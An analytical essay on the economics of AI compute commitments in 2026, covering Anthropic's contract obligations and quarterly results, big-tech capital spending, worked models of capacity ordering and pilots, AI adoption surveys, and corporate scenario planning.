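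Anthropic made up part of the shortfall at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company used $5 billion of computing power in the third quarter under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. These interim figures are unaudited.

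Ordering too little capacity was expensive for Anthropic but far from ruinous. The company has not disclosed how much extra it paid, but if the premium was 50%, the same capacity under long-term contracts would have cost about $1.7 billion less. The quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

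The largest cloud and internet companies also raised their plans during 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares their guidance on capital spending for the year, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
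| Total | at least 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft lowered its capital spending figure in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Anyone who uses capital spending to gauge AI demand could easily mistake such a cut for a fall in demand.

The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of minus $45 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's remained positive. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, which are also unaudited. Investors evidently doubted that the spending would pay off soon, but that doesn't show that the companies ordered too much.

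### How much capacity to order

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and earns 2 if customers use it. A company must order now, and demand will turn out to be either 3 units or 10. If it orders 3, it sells them all and makes a profit of 3 in either case. If it orders 10, it makes 10 when demand is high and loses 4 when demand is low. With p as the probability of high demand, the expected profit from the large order is

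10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

This exceeds 3 only if p is above 50%. More generally, an extra unit that costs 1 and earns r if customers use it is worth ordering when the chance of use is above 1/r. If price cuts lowered earnings per unit from 2 to 1.25, the company would need to be 80% sure of high demand. This matters for Anthropic, whose price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

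Both orders have a largest regret of 7, which occurs if demand is low for the large order and if demand is high for the small one. An order of 6.5 units would halve the largest regret to 3.5, but a company that trusted its probabilities would prefer either the large or the small order unless p was exactly 50%.

Other contracts let the company postpone part of the decision. It could pay 0.3 per unit for the right to buy 7 more units later at the original price, or buy them at short notice for 1.5 each.

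| Order | Profit if demand is low | Profit if demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 3 | 3 |
| 10 units | −4 | 10 |
| 3 units, with an option on 7 more | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 3 units, with 7 more at short notice | 3 | 6.5 |

If the company can always get capacity at short notice, relying on that is best when the probability of high demand is below 60%. The option is best between 60% and 70%, and the large order is best above 70%. But in a boom, other developers look for spare capacity at the same time. If the company has only a 50% chance of finding any, the option is best when the probability of high demand is between 40% and 70%.

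The option moves the risk to the supplier, which has to build the 7 units before it knows whether anyone will use them. Suppose each costs 0.8 to build. If demand is low and no other customer appears, the supplier loses 3.5 even after collecting the fees. It breaks even on average only if high demand is at least 50% likely. A supplier with many customers can offset low demand from some with high demand from others, but a general fall in demand for AI would affect all its customers.

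Staged orders spread the risk over time. A company can order three units now and decide on the rest when it knows more. This works only if the second batch arrives before customers go elsewhere. If delivery takes 18 months and the company waits six months to see how demand develops, the extra units arrive in two years. Securing land, permits and a power connection in advance shortens the wait and lets the company choose its chips later, when better ones may be available.

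### Who carries the risk at Anthropic

Observer reports that by 10 November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The company was due to pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Some payments run until 2045.

Press reports gave widely different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments because they counted different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) lists an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade and an estimate of up to $807 billion that includes spending Anthropic had not fully committed to. The company's own total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that it may pay under contracts without a fixed amount, according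 to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). However, about $214 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or include a right to cancel, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

The individual contracts distribute the risk in different ways, as these examples from Tom's Hardware show:

| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can reduce its payments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion to 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon; the minimum is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
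| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | By giving 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion into 2033 | It pays only for capacity that Nscale delivers, but has few ways to cancel |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion into 2034 | Either side can end most of the deal if Lambda does not secure the site in time |

SpaceXAI's capacity costs Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If Anthropic decided to leave, it would owe roughly $9 billion for the 90-day notice period, a small part of the headline amount. But SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose this capacity just when demand is highest.

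Much of the remaining risk falls on the companies that own the equipment and on their lenders. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Anthropic's promise to pay lets other companies borrow to build. Some power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so a power supplier still needs a customer after several generations of chips have been replaced.

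Anthropic's own customers have promised much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which moves some of the risk to them.

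Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic recently earned about two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio on these deals alone, it would need revenue of about $206 billion a year, three times its annualized third-quarter figure. It would reach that level in about nine months if revenue kept growing at the third-quarter rate, or in nearly three years if revenue grew 50% a year.

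Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that the company can easily pay if growth continues but may struggle if demand is close to saturation. But Anthropic has time to adjust. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what was due in the following year. It expected to raise another $84.6 billion from its stock-market listing and a related private sale, so shareholders would bear the first losses.

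Anthropic could also use idle capacity for research. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took less than a third of its computing budget, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. More research might produce a better product, but it doesn't itself bring in money to pay suppliers. The contracts also make safety pauses more expensive, because payments of $70.7 billion a year, or about $1.4 billion a week, are due whether or not the company is training a model.

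OpenAI depends heavily on one supplier. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion. These figures came from the press, not an official filing. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers.

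### How far other firms have adopted AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely between surveys. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) reports that 88% of businesses use AI in at least one function, up from 55% in 2022. The US Census Bureau surveys American firms of all sizes, including many small ones. By its measure, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok.

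A firm that uses AI in one function may have only a few employees using a chatbot. The consultancy McKinsey asked about deeper use in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. Of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This suggests that large companies are expanding their use of AI faster than they are profiting from it. However, the earnings question doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a firm that gained a little last year and a lot this year would give the same answer both times.

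A small group of high-spending AI customers is growing very quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing Claude customers spent on average about nine times as much as a year before. Such increases make planning difficult for finance directors, because a $1 million budget based on last year's bill could be $8 million too small.

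### Why the gains lag behind the tools

In software development, a large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in what reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

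A simple model reproduces this gap. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. If the model is right, even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only 56%, because people would still have to design, review and test the software. The flat downloads suggest another cause. Some of the extra software may have been of little use to anyone.

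Code review can become a bottleneck abruptly. If a team writes 10 changes a week and its senior engineers can check 12, they can keep up. If AI raises the number of changes to 28, the team can still release only 12, and 16 are added to the queue every week. The firm then needs more reviewers, better automated tests, or fewer and more useful changes. All of these require reorganising the work, which takes longer than buying an AI licence.

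Liability can keep people in the process even when the AI is usually right. Suppose an accounting firm saves £40 on each tax return by using AI, but 1% of the returns contain an error that costs the firm £5,000. The expected loss from errors is £50 per return, so the firm loses £10 per return if nobody checks the work. If a £30 human check catches every error, the firm saves £10 per return. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the expected loss is £5, and the firm saves £35 per return without the check. A modest technical improvement would more than triple the gain, although professional rules might still require a signature.

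These delays may be shorter for new firms, which have no old process to dismantle. Established companies that dismiss AI because last year's tools brought no profit could therefore face competitors whose costs have suddenly fallen.

### Waiting, piloting or committing

A firm that waits gets better and cheaper tools. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Suppose a firm needs a fixed amount of AI work that costs £1 million a year at current prices. A two-year contract with a 20% discount would cost £1.6 million. If prices fall by 40% after six months, a firm without a contract pays only £1.4 million. The contract is cheaper only if prices fall by less than about 27%, or if the supplier passes later price cuts on to the firm.

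The larger decision is usually whether to reorganise the work. In another invented example, a full roll-out costs 6 and saves 4 a year for three years if the tool suits the firm, but saves nothing if it does not. A six-month pilot costs 0.2 and shows whether the tool suits the firm. A firm that waits a year learns this from its competitors and pays 5 for the roll-out, but has only two years of savings left.

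| Choice | Net gain if the tool works | Net gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 6 | −6 |
| Pilot first | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Wait a year | 3 | 0 |

The pilot is the best choice if the tool has a 20% to 73% chance of working. Waiting is better below that range, and committing immediately is better above it. Waiting looks worse if competitors keep their results secret or use the year to win customers.

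The World Economic Forum recommends starting with small, controlled experiments on the lowest-risk problems. This limits the damage from failure, but a company learns little about liability or customer complaints from a pilot that sorts internal emails. Enthusiastic volunteers may also get better results than the rest of the staff would. A more informative pilot would include some difficult cases, have people check every result, and record how long the checks take.

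AI may improve considerably before a six-month pilot ends, so the firm should keep its test cases and rerun them on each new model, as the benefits ministry does with its past claims. Clean data, trained reviewers and good tests remain useful when the firm changes supplier. Instructions and software written for one model may not, so the firm should make its smallest long-term commitments to these.

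### Scenario planning in firms

Corporate scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s a team led by Pierre Wack presented managers with futures in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. Wack wanted managers to question their assumption that oil would stay cheap and plentiful. After the 1973 oil shock, many people credited the exercise with helping Shell respond faster than its competitors. Shell's problem resembled that of today's cloud companies, because refineries and tankers, like data centers, take years to build and are expensive to leave idle.

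The World Economic Forum developed its four scenarios for 2030 with corporate strategy chiefs and other experts. The scenarios combine two uncertainties: whether AI advances exponentially or gradually, and whether workers have the skills to use it. An insurer could use the scenarios to test a plan to sign a three-year contract with one AI supplier and rebuild its claims process around that supplier's system.

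| Future | AI progress | Workers' AI skills | Weakness of the insurer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Better tools appear long before the contract ends |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Few staff can supervise the system or work without it |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Gradual | Widespread | The AI boom has collapsed, and the supplier may raise prices or close |
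| Stalled Progress | Gradual | Limited | The insurer cannot find people to complete the reorganisation |

A right to change supplier would help in Supercharged Progress and Co-Pilot Economy, while training would help in the other two futures. The insurer could add both to its plan without deciding which future is most likely. It should negotiate the right to change supplier before signing the contract, because a supplier has little reason to offer it afterwards.

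Some of the investment figures in these futures already look dated. In Supercharged Progress, investment in AI totals more than $1.3 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan to spend more than half that amount in 2026, though not all of it on AI. Companies that use these futures should update the investment figures and add a case in which spending far exceeds the forecast but profits do not follow.

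The World Economic Forum also lists nine "no-regret" strategies, such as investing in data and aligning technology with training. These are sensible, but the Forum doesn't estimate what they would cost. Sarma and colleagues more usefully suggest asking how the outlook changes under different decisions. The insurer could calculate what it would lose under a one-year and a three-year contract if prices halved, then negotiate over the difference.

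There is little evidence that such planning improves results. Shell's story concerns one company and one crisis, and nobody knows how the same managers would have acted without the scenarios. Successful firms may also have more time and money for planning, so if firms that use scenarios do better, their success may have led to the planning rather than resulted from it.

Anthropic's results are also ambiguous. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to buying capacity well in advance. But the ratio also rises when a company orders too little capacity and runs all of it at full load. To judge its planning, Anthropic would have to compare each order with what happened later, counting the customers it turned away, the premium it paid for short-term capacity, and any idle machines.
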